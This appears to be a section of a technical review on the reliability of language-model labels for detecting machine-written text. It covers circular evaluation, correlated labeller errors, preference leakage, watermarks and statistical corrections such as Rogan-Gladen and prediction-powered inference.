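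Stronger changes of style can still mislead smaller models. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested three older models with seven or eight billion parameters on news articles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten, giving false stories the style of CNN or The New York Times and true stories the style of a tabloid. On one collection of articles, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 87% to 37% with the most damaging combination of styles. All three models fell below 50% accuracy on all three collections but remained highly confident in their answers.

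An accuracy below 50% means the style was pushing the models towards the wrong label. The study doesn't separate mistakes on true articles from mistakes on false ones, so either kind may account for most of the drop. Tone seems to matter more than machine authorship. When GPT-3.5 rewrote articles in a neutral or objective tone, the models' confidence matched their accuracy about as well as before, and on GossipCop their accuracy rose slightly. Sensational and emotional rewrites caused most of the decline. Singh and colleagues point out that such text might make these models worse at any task. They could test this by asking the models for the topic of the same articles.

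### What search and sources add

A labeller without sources can use only an article's style and whatever it learned about the subject in training. In the study by Schuster and colleagues, one volunteer labelled Grover's answers from the text alone and scored an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the classifier's 0.71. Another volunteer, who could look things up, scored 0.84. Because each condition had only one volunteer, some of the gap may reflect differences between the two people.

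To check an article against sources, a labeller first splits it into separate claims and adds any missing names, dates and places. For example, "They voted to shut it" becomes "The town council voted on 3 May to close the library." The labeller then searches for evidence on each claim and compares the claim with what it finds. Splitting and rewriting the text removes most of the article's style before the labeller judges whether the claims are true.

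*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models with and without web search on about 6,100 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Without search, standard models had F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reasoned before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but two Gemini models did worse with search than without it.

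Much of GPT-4o's gain may have come from finding published answers, since it linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its responses. When the researchers gave models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score reached 0.90. Those summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, and the right summary was among the six supplied 98% of the time, so the models often only had to copy the verdict. Finding an existing fact-check is useful when a false claim is circulating again, but these scores are weak evidence of how well models label claims that nobody has checked.

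Newer systems are often good at finding recent news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots answered an average of 88.1% of questions about emerging news correctly, and the best reached about 95%. Results still depend heavily on the system. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), 13 models with web search scored between 11% and 90%. Questions like these have answers that someone has reported, but an invented story may have no coverage, so the labeller has to decide whether the lack of coverage means the story is false.

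A lack of other reports is strong evidence against a machine-written story that a volcano has erupted in Massachusetts, but much weaker evidence against one about a small town's library vote. Yao and colleagues found that models were worse at checking claims from local stories than from national ones. With search results, GPT-4 left fewer claims without a verdict, but it made more wrong judgements as well as more right ones. It tended to guess even when the search found nothing.

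A third label, "unverifiable", would avoid some of these guesses. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that a model had written. As the subjects became more obscure, the share confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56%, but the share found false stayed below 2%. Most of the change came from claims for which no evidence was found either way. A labeller who could only choose "true" or "false" would have had to guess at these. For local news and new events, Yao and colleagues suggest bringing in a person, who could, for example, call the council and ask how it voted.

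## Training and testing detectors on model-written labels

A researcher who has no texts of known origin could ask a language model to label some texts, then train a detector on those labels. The model's mistakes then become part of the training data, and of the test data too if the researcher labels it the same way.

Suppose the researcher has 10,000 texts, of which 500 are machine-written. The labeller has a false positive rate of 3.6% and a false negative rate of 13.4%, the averages that Yuan and colleagues found for 2026 models on text from models of the same generation.

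| | Labelled "machine" | Labelled "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 433 | 67 | 500 |
| Human-written | 342 | 9,158 | 9,500 |
| Total | 775 | 9,225 | 10,000 |

The labels are 95.9% accurate, with 409 of the 10,000 wrong. But most of the mistakes are among the 775 texts labelled "machine", of which 342, or 44%, are human-written.

Balancing the training set raises the share of wrong labels. Researchers often train on equal numbers of texts with each label, so that a detector can't do well by classifying every text as human. If they keep all 775 texts labelled "machine" and draw 775 of the others at random, about 348 of the 1,550 labels will be wrong, or 22%.

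### Scoring a detector against wrong labels

The table shows how four detectors would score if the researcher tested them on these 10,000 texts and treated the labels as correct.

| Detector | True accuracy | Accuracy against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 95.91% |
| Makes exactly the labeller's mistakes | 95.91% | 100% |
| Has the labeller's error rates but makes unrelated mistakes | 95.91% | 92.25% |
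| Always answers "human" | 95.00% | 92.25% |

The copy of the labeller scores higher than the perfect detector when both are tested against the labeller's labels. The perfect detector appears to miss 44% of the machine texts because it correctly labels as human the 342 human texts that the labeller called machine-written. The third detector is exactly as accurate as the copy, yet it scores no better than a detector that ignores the text.

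This is circular evaluation. The test measures agreement with the labeller, which gives an advantage to any detector trained on the labeller's answers.

The choice of labeller can determine which of two detectors appears to be wrong. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled "machine" and half "human". GPTZero gave the same label to 392 of the "machine" articles and 490 of the "human" ones, counting its "mixed" verdicts as "machine". If Pangram's labels are correct, GPTZero missed 108 of 500 machine-written articles, or 22%. If GPTZero's are correct, Pangram wrongly flagged those 108 among 598 human-written articles, or 18%. The detectors gave the same label to 88.2% of the articles, but without knowing the articles' true origin, we can't tell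 which detector was right about the 108.

AI-written texts that a detector misses can also distort research that uses the detector's labels as data. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) compares applicants whose essays the detectors flagged with those whose essays they didn't. The study couldn't estimate the false negative rate, because the researchers didn't know which applicants had used AI. Any AI user the detectors missed counts as a non-user, so the results may describe only detectable AI use.

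A test can overstate a detector's accuracy even when every label is correct. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's open detector caught 89.9% of fully machine-written English texts in their test collections. Without the collection that had also supplied the detector's training texts, the figure was 72.5%.

### Why random errors partly wash out

Training teaches a detector how often the labeller answers "machine" for texts with particular features, such as certain phrases or sentence lengths. Suppose the labeller's errors are random, so that each human text has the same 3.6% chance of a wrong label and each machine text the same 13.4% chance, whatever its style. Then in any large group of similar texts,

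share labelled "machine" = 0.036 + 0.83 × true machine share,

where 0.83 is 1 − 0.036 − 0.134. If 90% of a group is machine-written, the labeller marks about 78% of it "machine". If 10% is machine-written, it marks about 12%. These shares are wrong, but the groups stay in the right order, so the detector can still learn which features suggest a machine. With a cut-off of one half, it will flag a group when the true machine share is above 56%, which is not far from the 50% it would use with correct labels.

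The errors average out only partly, because real training sets are limited in size. In a small set, several wrong labels may fall on similar texts by chance. A large detector can also memorise individual mistakes if it trains on the same texts for too long.

Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective*, trained detectors after flipping 10% of the labels at random, and their method for improving existing detectors still worked. But they designed it mainly for labels that are only roughly right, such as "machine" for a text in which a person wrote a quarter of the sentences.

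Wu and colleagues also tried two standard techniques for learning from noisy labels, but these made a RoBERTa-based detector worse in most cases. They think this is because the techniques are designed to find a limited number of wrong labels, whereas the labels here were correct but inexact. The techniques might also work poorly when a labeller makes the same mistake on every text of one kind, since those labels are consistent with each other and don't stand out as errors.

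### Errors that the detector learns

Suppose 433 of the 500 machine texts are polished and 67 are chatty, with typos and slang. The table compares two labellers that each miss 67 machine texts.

| Labeller's errors | Polished texts labelled "machine" | Chatty texts labelled "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 375 of 433 | 58 of 67 |
| All in one style | 433 of 433 | 0 of 67 |

If the labelling errors are random, most of the chatty machine texts have the right label, so the detector can learn to catch them. The second labeller marks all of these texts as human, so a detector trained on its labels will probably do the same.

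Labelling more texts doesn't help. In a set of 100,000 texts with the same mix, the second labeller would mislabel all 670 chatty texts, so the detector would still have no correct example of one to learn from. If the same labeller also labels the test set, the detector's errors on chatty texts count as correct answers. The researcher may then see a score near 100% and have no reason to look for a problem.

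In a study by Burger and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo failed to recognise any of Gemini's casual-style texts as machine-written, so a detector trained on its labels would have had no correctly labelled examples of those texts.

False positives can also be systematic. Visokay and colleagues set the open Pangram detector's cut-off to flag 1% of human texts in a test collection. At that cut-off, it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The flags also clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them. A new detector trained on Pangram's labels could learn to associate those templates with machine writing.

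A labeller may also miss most of a new model's text. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, had several models rewrite the abstracts of scientific papers. The detector Pangram was nearly perfect on text from older models, but it flagged only 34% of the abstracts from GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as wholly or partly machine-written. Pangram's developer reported that it caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text, and Ren and colleagues suggest that text length or their unusual prompt and data might explain the difference. A version of Pangram released in May did much better on their abstracts. Labels collected from Pangram before that update would have marked most of the GPT-5.4 abstracts as human-written.

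A second labeller will reveal such gaps only if it makes different mistakes. On one test collection, the commercial Pangram 4 missed 36% of the machine texts that the open version had missed, but only 4% of those the open version had caught. The errors of Binoculars, a zero-shot detector, were more independent of the open version's. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 that Visokay and colleagues would expect if their false positives were unrelated. Their misses on machine text were still moderately correlated, so even very different methods may miss some of the same texts.

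### Where model labels have worked

Training on model-written labels can produce a good classifier. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, did this to detect lexical bias (loaded wording) in news sentences. For each sentence, they gave three open models up to eight human-labelled examples and used the majority vote as the label. The resulting dataset, Anno-lexical, has 48,330 sentences, and they trained a small RoBERTa classifier on about 34,000 of them.

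The classifier's test set was 1,000 sentences from BABE, a collection labeled by human experts. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for guessing.

| Labeller or classifier | Score on BABE |
|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.569 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.588 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.614 |
| Majority vote of the three | 0.639 |
| RoBERTa trained on the majority vote | 0.662 |
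| RoBERTa trained on human labels | 0.678 |

The classifier beat all three models that had labelled its training data, as well as their combined vote. One would expect this if some of the models' errors were random. The vote removes some mistakes that only one model makes, and training on thousands of sentences can average out others.

The classifier trained on human labels scored slightly higher with only about 3,000 training sentences, but it had an advantage because those sentences came from the same collection as the test. On a different collection, the classifier trained on model labels did better, 0.205 to 0.174, though both scores are poor. When Horych and colleagues cut the model-labelled training set to 3,000 sentences, the classifier's score on BABE fell to 0.638.

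The classifier trained on model labels also seems to have picked up some of their flaws. It wrongly flagged more neutral sentences than the classifier trained on human labels, and its labels changed more often when the researchers swapped one place, name or minority group for another. When they swapped minority groups, its label stayed the same 85.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the other classifier.

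In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) used models to write test questions as well as label them. Their 154 datasets test how language models behave, for example whether a model repeats back the answer a user prefers. Crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, sometimes more often than with the labels in comparable human-written datasets.

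Neither study settles whether models can label a text's origin well enough to train or test detectors. In both studies, people could check a label by reading the text, because they could see loaded wording in a sentence or which answer to a question showed a particular behaviour. But readers usually can't verify whether a person or a model wrote a text, so crowdworkers' agreement with an origin label would be weak evidence that it is correct.

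The sentences in Anno-lexical also came from news articles, so the labellers had no particular connection to the writers. A model that labels text as human-written or machine-written may write in a similar way to the model that generated the text, though Yuan and colleagues found that models were not consistently worse at labelling their own text.

Overall agreement can also be high when many of the labels for a rare class are wrong. The labels in the 10,000-text example are 95.9% accurate, which is within the range Perez and colleagues report, but 44% of the texts labelled "machine" are human-written.

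### Training on inferred origin labels

The direct test would be to train a detector on a chatbot's labels and score it on texts of known origin. Few, if any, published studies seem to do this. The closest work infers the training labels in other ways.

Gallé, Rozen and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, started by mixing equal numbers of passages from popular old books and passages by GPT-2. They searched the collection for phrases of at least 20 characters that occurred three or more times, such as "In the latter part of the". These phrases look ordinary in a single passage, but GPT-2 repeated them across passages more often than people did.

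They picked 20 of the phrases at random, labelled the passages containing them "machine" and added an equal number of passages labelled "human". They trained a small classifier on these labels, then repeated the process with other phrases, up to 100 times. They combined the predictions of all the classifiers into a final score for each passage.

Gallé and colleagues found that, for the largest GPT-2 they used, with nucleus sampling, only 57.6% of the passages containing a repeated phrase were machine-written. When the "human" examples were known to be human, more than 80% of the 5,000 highest-scoring passages were machine-written. The share was still around 70% when they drew the "human" examples at random from the mixed collection, so that half of those labels were wrong.

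Even labels this poor can train a useful classifier. In the second case, about 58% of the passages labelled "machine" were machine-written, compared with 50% of those labelled "human", so the labels were still slightly informative. Each classifier also used different phrases, and combining them would cancel some of their mistakes. However, a classifier trained on correct labels did much better. The method needs a collection with a lot of machine text, and Gallé and colleagues tested it only on GPT-2 and on collections that were half machine-written.

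Ren and colleagues used a newer method in which the detector labels part of its own training data. It starts with sentences that people are known to have written and an unlabelled mixture of human and machine sentences. The program repeats three steps:

1. It estimates what share of the mixture is human-written.
2. It sets aside that share of the mixture, choosing the sentences that the detector rates as most human.
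3. It trains the detector with the remaining sentences as examples of machine writing.

If the program estimated that 95% of the 10,000 texts were human-written, it would set aside 9,500 and treat the other 500 as machine-written. In theory, the best detector labels as few texts in the mixture "human" as possible while still labelling all the known human texts "human". It will also label the human texts in the mixture "human", as long as they resemble the known ones.

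Ren and colleagues tested the method on text of known origin. A detector trained in the usual way on text from Llama 3.3 70B caught only 55% of text from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Detectors trained with unlabelled text from gpt-oss-120b did about as well as one trained on correctly labelled text from that model, and sometimes better.

Unlike asking a chatbot for all the labels, this method uses known human sentences, which limit how far the detector can drift. But those sentences can go out of date. To simulate this, Ren and colleagues trained an ordinary detector on human abstracts from 2010 and machine versions of them. It correctly labelled 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% from 2020. A version of their method that used known machine text instead of known human text stayed at about 90%, though it was worse at catching machine text.

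### Preference leakage

The evidence of circular evaluation is more direct for quality labels. A developer may train a model, called the student, on answers that a stronger model wrote, then use that stronger model to judge the student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that such a judge often favours its own student. Preference leakage differs from self-preference because the judge is scoring another model's text.

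The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two sets of questions. For each student in a pair, Li and colleagues computed

excess = (win rate with its own teacher as judge − average win rate with both teachers) / average win rate with both teachers.

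The preference leakage score is the average excess of the two students. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so its excess is 20%. If one student is better and wins equally often under both judges, its excess is zero.

Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6%. If the two students were evenly matched, each would win about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher was the judge and 38% when the other teacher was. The corresponding Qwen students scored 27.9%. But the scores for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero, perhaps because those two models have similar preferences.

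The score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers. The table gives the results for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| The training answers came from | Score |
|---|---|
| the judge itself | 23.6% |
| an earlier student of the judge, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
| a model in the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| a model in the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

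The second row shows that the bias can persist through an extra generation of training. The score also rose with the proportion of machine-written answers in the training data, and there was no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared.

When Li and colleagues asked the judges to recognise their students' text, they could not do so reliably. But a BERT classifier trained on the three students' answers identified which student had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the answers did contain traces of the teacher. Having another model rewrite the answers in a different style cut the score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that the judges respond to style even when they can't identify its source.

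These results concern quality, so they don't show that a labeller would favour a related detector when labelling texts as human- or machine-written. Researchers could test this by having two models label the same texts, training one detector on each set of labels and scoring both detectors against both sets. If each detector did best against its own labeller's labels, researchers could use the texts' known origins to measure how much of that advantage came from copying the labeller's mistakes.

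## Checking and replacing model-written labels

If a model labels both the training texts and the test texts, the data will not reveal its mistakes. Researchers need at least some labels from another source, such as text generated for the purpose, human readers, a dedicated detector or a watermark. They can also keep the model's labels and correct the totals calculated from them.

### Generating the machine half

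Known-origin labels are the best place to start because they involve no judgement of style. Jabarian and Imas (2025) used such labels to audit four detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago study. They collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including Amazon and restaurant reviews, and had four models each write a counterpart to every passage.

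Text from before chatbots seems safe to label as human. Visokay and colleagues sampled 20,100 web pages from before 2022, of which the open Pangram detector had flagged 1,593 as machine-written. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only two pages in the sample, and neither was among the 1,593. The open detector had therefore almost certainly mistaken human text for machine text.

Pairing each human text with a machine-written one on the same subject keeps the subjects the same in both sets. If the human reviews were of phones sold in 2019 and the machine reviews were of current phones, a detector could do well just by recognising the older phones.

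Even paired texts can differ for reasons unrelated to authorship. For *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) reduced 3,000 human-written social media posts about disasters to lists of facts, such as the place and the number of deaths, and had a version of Qwen2.5-7B write a new post from each list. They then trained a simple classifier on seven surface features of the posts.

| Feature | Human posts | Machine posts |
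|---|---|---|
| "RT" (the mark of a repost) with no username | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| Username | 42.8% | 6.1% |
| Hashtag | 46.0% | 29.3% |
| Link | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Long dash | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Average number of words | 15.3 | 12.8 |
| Average number of characters | 95.2 | 79.3 |

The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.784 with no other information about the wording. Some of these differences were accidental. When the researchers deleted usernames that the model had invented, they left the "RT" in front of them, so every text in this collection with a lone "RT" was machine-written.

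Zhou and Zhan also trained a detector on a language model's internal representations of the posts. It scored 0.733, lower than the simple classifier. When they removed the usernames, links, hashtags, dashes and stray "RT"s from every post and retrained the detector, its score fell to 0.594, a loss of about 60% of its advantage over guessing. The lower score is also an imperfect measure of skill. People may really use more hashtags than models do, in which case the cleaning removed a genuine clue. But the cleaning did not equalise the lengths of the posts, so the detector could still use length.

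In an earlier version of the training collection, about 87% of the human posts began with a leftover category word such as "earthquake", compared with 17% of the machine posts. A detector that checked only for such a word would have been right about 85% of the time. The researchers found the problem when they reviewed the posts by hand.

Length needs particular care, because models often write more or less than people do. A researcher can put a target length in the prompt and cut texts that are too long, but the cut can also show that a model wrote the text. In a 2026 test of detectors by the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 wrote about one and a half times as much as requested. The team cut the model's passages at the end of a sentence, but noticed that they then stopped mid-thought, so it removed the last sentences of other passages too, to hide the difference.

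A known-origin collection also covers only the generators and prompts that the researcher thought to include. Its human-written texts can go out of date, as Ren and colleagues found with scientific abstracts from 2010.

### Experienced readers

Some people can label machine text very accurately. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired five readers who often used language models for writing or editing. Each read 300 non-fiction articles, half of them written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. The machine articles had the same titles as the human ones and were similar in length. The readers received no training and never learned which answers were wrong.

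| Reader | Machine articles missed | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 40.7% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The majority vote of the five readers was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. If the readers made mistakes independently, their individual error rates would produce one or two wrong votes. The result is consistent with that, but one error is too few to establish that their mistakes are independent.

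Relying on a single reader would be risky. Reader 3 caught at least 26 of the 30 machine articles in each of the first three rounds, but only five of the 30 written by o1-pro and none of the 30 that o1-pro wrote to sound more human. This reader took informal writing as a sign of a human author.

Experience with language models made a large difference. Four other readers, who didn't use them for writing, caught about 57% of the machine articles in the first round but wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. They still rated their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2026) reports that human annotators were also generally poor at labelling student essays. They showed no significant bias against any group of students, whereas several of the 16 detectors in the study were more likely to flag essays by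 English learners.

Russell and colleagues paid $2 for each text a reader labelled, and the whole study cost about $4,900. At $2 per label, having five readers label 10,000 reviews would cost $100,000. GPT-5.2 would cost roughly $10 at the price Hakimi and colleagues paid. Expert readers are therefore affordable for a sample but rarely for a whole collection. It is also unclear how well they would label two-line reviews, which contain far fewer clues than an article.

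### Dedicated detectors

Companies usually train the detectors they sell on large collections of labelled text, so these detectors may be much more accurate than a chatbot. The table shows how the four detectors in Jabarian and Imas's audit did on Amazon reviews of about 80 words. The last column gives the range across text from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Detector | Human reviews wrongly flagged | Machine reviews missed |
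|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0.0–0.5% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 0.0–1.6% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5.0% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2's text | 30.6% | 25.5–51.0% |

These figures show each detector at its best, because the researchers chose the cut-off for each kind of text using the same texts they scored. They picked the cut-off with the largest gap between the share of machine texts caught and the share of human texts flagged. Pangram's best cut-off was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and almost 1 for novels. Someone without reviews whose origin was known would have no way to find the right value. The human passages also came from well-known public collections, which the companies may have used to train their detectors.

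Epoch AI used each detector's default setting instead. The team collected 495 passages of about 500 words each, written by 99 authors before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote imitations and basic versions. For each imitation, the model received five real passages by one author and wrote something new in the same style. For each basic version, it received only a short request, such as one for a story about a lost dog.

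| Detector | Human passages flagged | Basic versions missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

On average, the detectors missed about 13% of the imitations but almost none of the basic versions. Pangram did worst on Gemini's scientific imitations, missing 16 of 33. A researcher who tested a detector only on text from simple prompts would think it nearly perfect, and a new detector trained on its labels would learn to label good imitations as human.

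Pangram and GPTZero produced no false positives on 495 passages, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that their false positive rate is zero. Even if the passages were independent, a detector with a true rate of 0.6% would make no errors on them about one time in 20. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 57 of 9,500 human texts. Companies also update their detectors without notice, so a researcher should record the version used and test the detector again after an update.

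### Watermarks

A watermark can give a known-origin label to text that the researcher didn't generate. In one common design, before the program draws each word, it uses a secret key and the preceding words to list half the vocabulary, then makes the listed words somewhat more likely. Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count how many of the text's words were on them.

A person who doesn't know the key will pick a listed word about half the time, or about 100 times in 200 words. The probability that 140 or more of the 200 words would be on their lists by chance is less than one in 10 million. In a review of 20 words, the same proportion is only 14 words, and about 6% of human reviews would reach that number by chance.

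A clear watermark in a long text is strong evidence that a particular developer's model generated much of it. The watermark doesn't identify the person who requested the text.

A missing watermark is much weaker evidence of a human author. The generator's developer may not use watermarks, or the text may be too short for one to be detected. Zhou and Zhan point out that editing and paraphrasing can also weaken the mark. A researcher who labelled every unmarked review "human" would put all the text from models without watermarks in the human half of the training set.

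### Correcting a total

If the researcher needs only the share of machine text in a collection, a model's labels may be good enough after the correction for known error rates:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate).

In the example with 10,000 texts, the labeller flagged 775, or 7.75%, with a false positive rate of 3.6% and a false negative rate of 13.4%. The formula gives (0.0775 − 0.036) / 0.83, which is the true share, 5%. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction when a model judges whether answers are right.

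The correction fixes the total because wrong flags and missed texts occur at predictable rates in a large collection, but 342 of the 775 flagged texts are still mislabeled.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the error rates. Suppose the researcher estimates the false positive rate from 200 human texts. A labeller with a true rate of 3.6% will usually flag between two and 12 of them, so the estimated rate will be between 1% and 6%. The corrected share could then range from about 8% down to 2%. If the estimated rate exceeded 7.75%, the formula would give a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such results with zero and calculates an interval that reflects the uncertainty in the error rates.

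The texts used to estimate the rates must also resemble those in the collection. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* meets this requirement for human text by measuring false positives on essays that applicants to the same institution submitted before ChatGPT. The false negative rate is harder to estimate, since the researcher doesn't know which models and prompts produced the machine texts. Visokay and colleagues dropped a test collection that had also supplied their detector's training texts. Keeping it would have lowered their estimated share of machine text by about a fifth. They finally estimated that in August 2026, 24% of web pages contained text that a model had written or edited.

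Some labellers make too many errors for a correction to work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 50%, the denominator is 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of ten points in the result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked an automated agent's conversations for faults. The model flagged none in one batch, so no correction could recover the true number.

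### Prediction-powered inference

Another method uses a random sample of texts whose true labels the researcher has found out. It doesn't need separate error rates, only the labeller's average error on the sample:

estimated share = observed share in the unchecked texts − (observed share in the sample − true share in the sample).

Suppose the researcher checks 400 of the 10,000 texts and finds 20 machine texts, while the model had flagged 31 of the same 400. The model overestimated the share of machine texts by 11 in 400, or 2.75 percentage points. Subtracting this from the model's estimate of 7.75% gives 5%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives the right answer on average whatever kind of mistakes the model makes.

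Replacing the model's labels with the correct ones for the 400 texts would lower the overall share only from 7.75% to 7.64%, because the other 9,600 labels would keep their errors. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that this kind of mixture of corrected and uncorrected labels can remain biased.

The difference between the observed shares can also have a weight:

estimated share = true share in the sample + λ × (observed share in the unchecked texts − observed share in the sample).

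Setting λ = 0 ignores the model's labels, and setting λ = 1 gives the same formula as before. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, and a good choice makes it more precise. The table applies formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to this example, where the true share is 5%. The margins are in percentage points.

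| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| The 400 checked texts alone | ±2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the same 400 texts | ±2.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±2.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (about 0.53) | ±1.6 |

The model's 9,600 other labels add little unless the researcher adjusts their weight. With the best weight, they improve the estimate about as much as checking another 300 texts would. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the model, but its error rates can come from a separate collection of texts whose origin is known, so the researcher may not need to check any of the 10,000 texts.

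The researcher must choose the sample at random or know each text's chance of selection. *Large Language Model Hacking* describes a version of the method that uses these known chances, which would let the researcher check more of the flagged texts and adjust for the uneven sampling.

True labels for origin are hard to get, which is the main difficulty, since readers can only guess whether a person or a model wrote a review. If the five expert readers wrongly flagged 2% of human texts, the estimated share of machine-written text would be almost two percentage points too high, and prediction-powered inference would not remove the error. Records such as saved drafts would be better evidence, where the researcher can get them.

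### Panels of models

A researcher may instead have several models from different families label each text and take the majority label. If three labellers are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority label is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority label is still wrong 10% of the time.

A common way to measure the overlap is the effective number of labellers,

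effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of labellers and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6.

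The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On another set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. All nine models agreed on 319 of the first 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Some of the shared errors may come from items on which the 100 people were divided.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers.

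*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models that chose the better of two answers. The errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small open one averaged only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the small models were much less accurate.

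None of these three studies tested origin labels, but the evidence on detectors suggests that they can share errors too. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) revisits the essays by non-native English speakers that Liang and colleagues tested. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the 91 essays as machine-written. If their errors had been unrelated, all seven would have flagged about three of the same essays, but all seven flagged 18 of them. Even a unanimous flag is therefore not proof that a text is machine-written.

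Combining different methods looks more promising than combining different model families. The open Pangram detector and Binoculars had unrelated false positives, and they also shared fewer misses than the two Pangram detectors did. On one test collection, Visokay and colleagues measured a correlation between misses of 0.27 for the first pair and 0.43 for the second. Researchers could calculate such correlations for chatbots from the 233,428 judgements that Yuan and colleagues collected.

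### Leaving some texts undecided

A labeller that must answer "human" or "machine" has to guess when a text could have been written by either. In *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2024), three computer science students labelled 100 texts by humans and 100 by ChatGPT, and could answer "undecided" instead of guessing.

| Actual origin | Labelled "machine" | Labelled "human" | Undecided |
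|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 21 | 0 | 79 |
| Human | 0 | 85 | 15 |

All 106 definite labels were correct, but the texts that received them were not a fair sample of the collection. Machine texts make up half of the collection but only 20% of the texts with a definite label. Dropping the undecided texts would therefore make machine text seem much less common than it is. It would also leave only the most obvious machine texts for training a detector, and a test on the remaining texts would be too easy.

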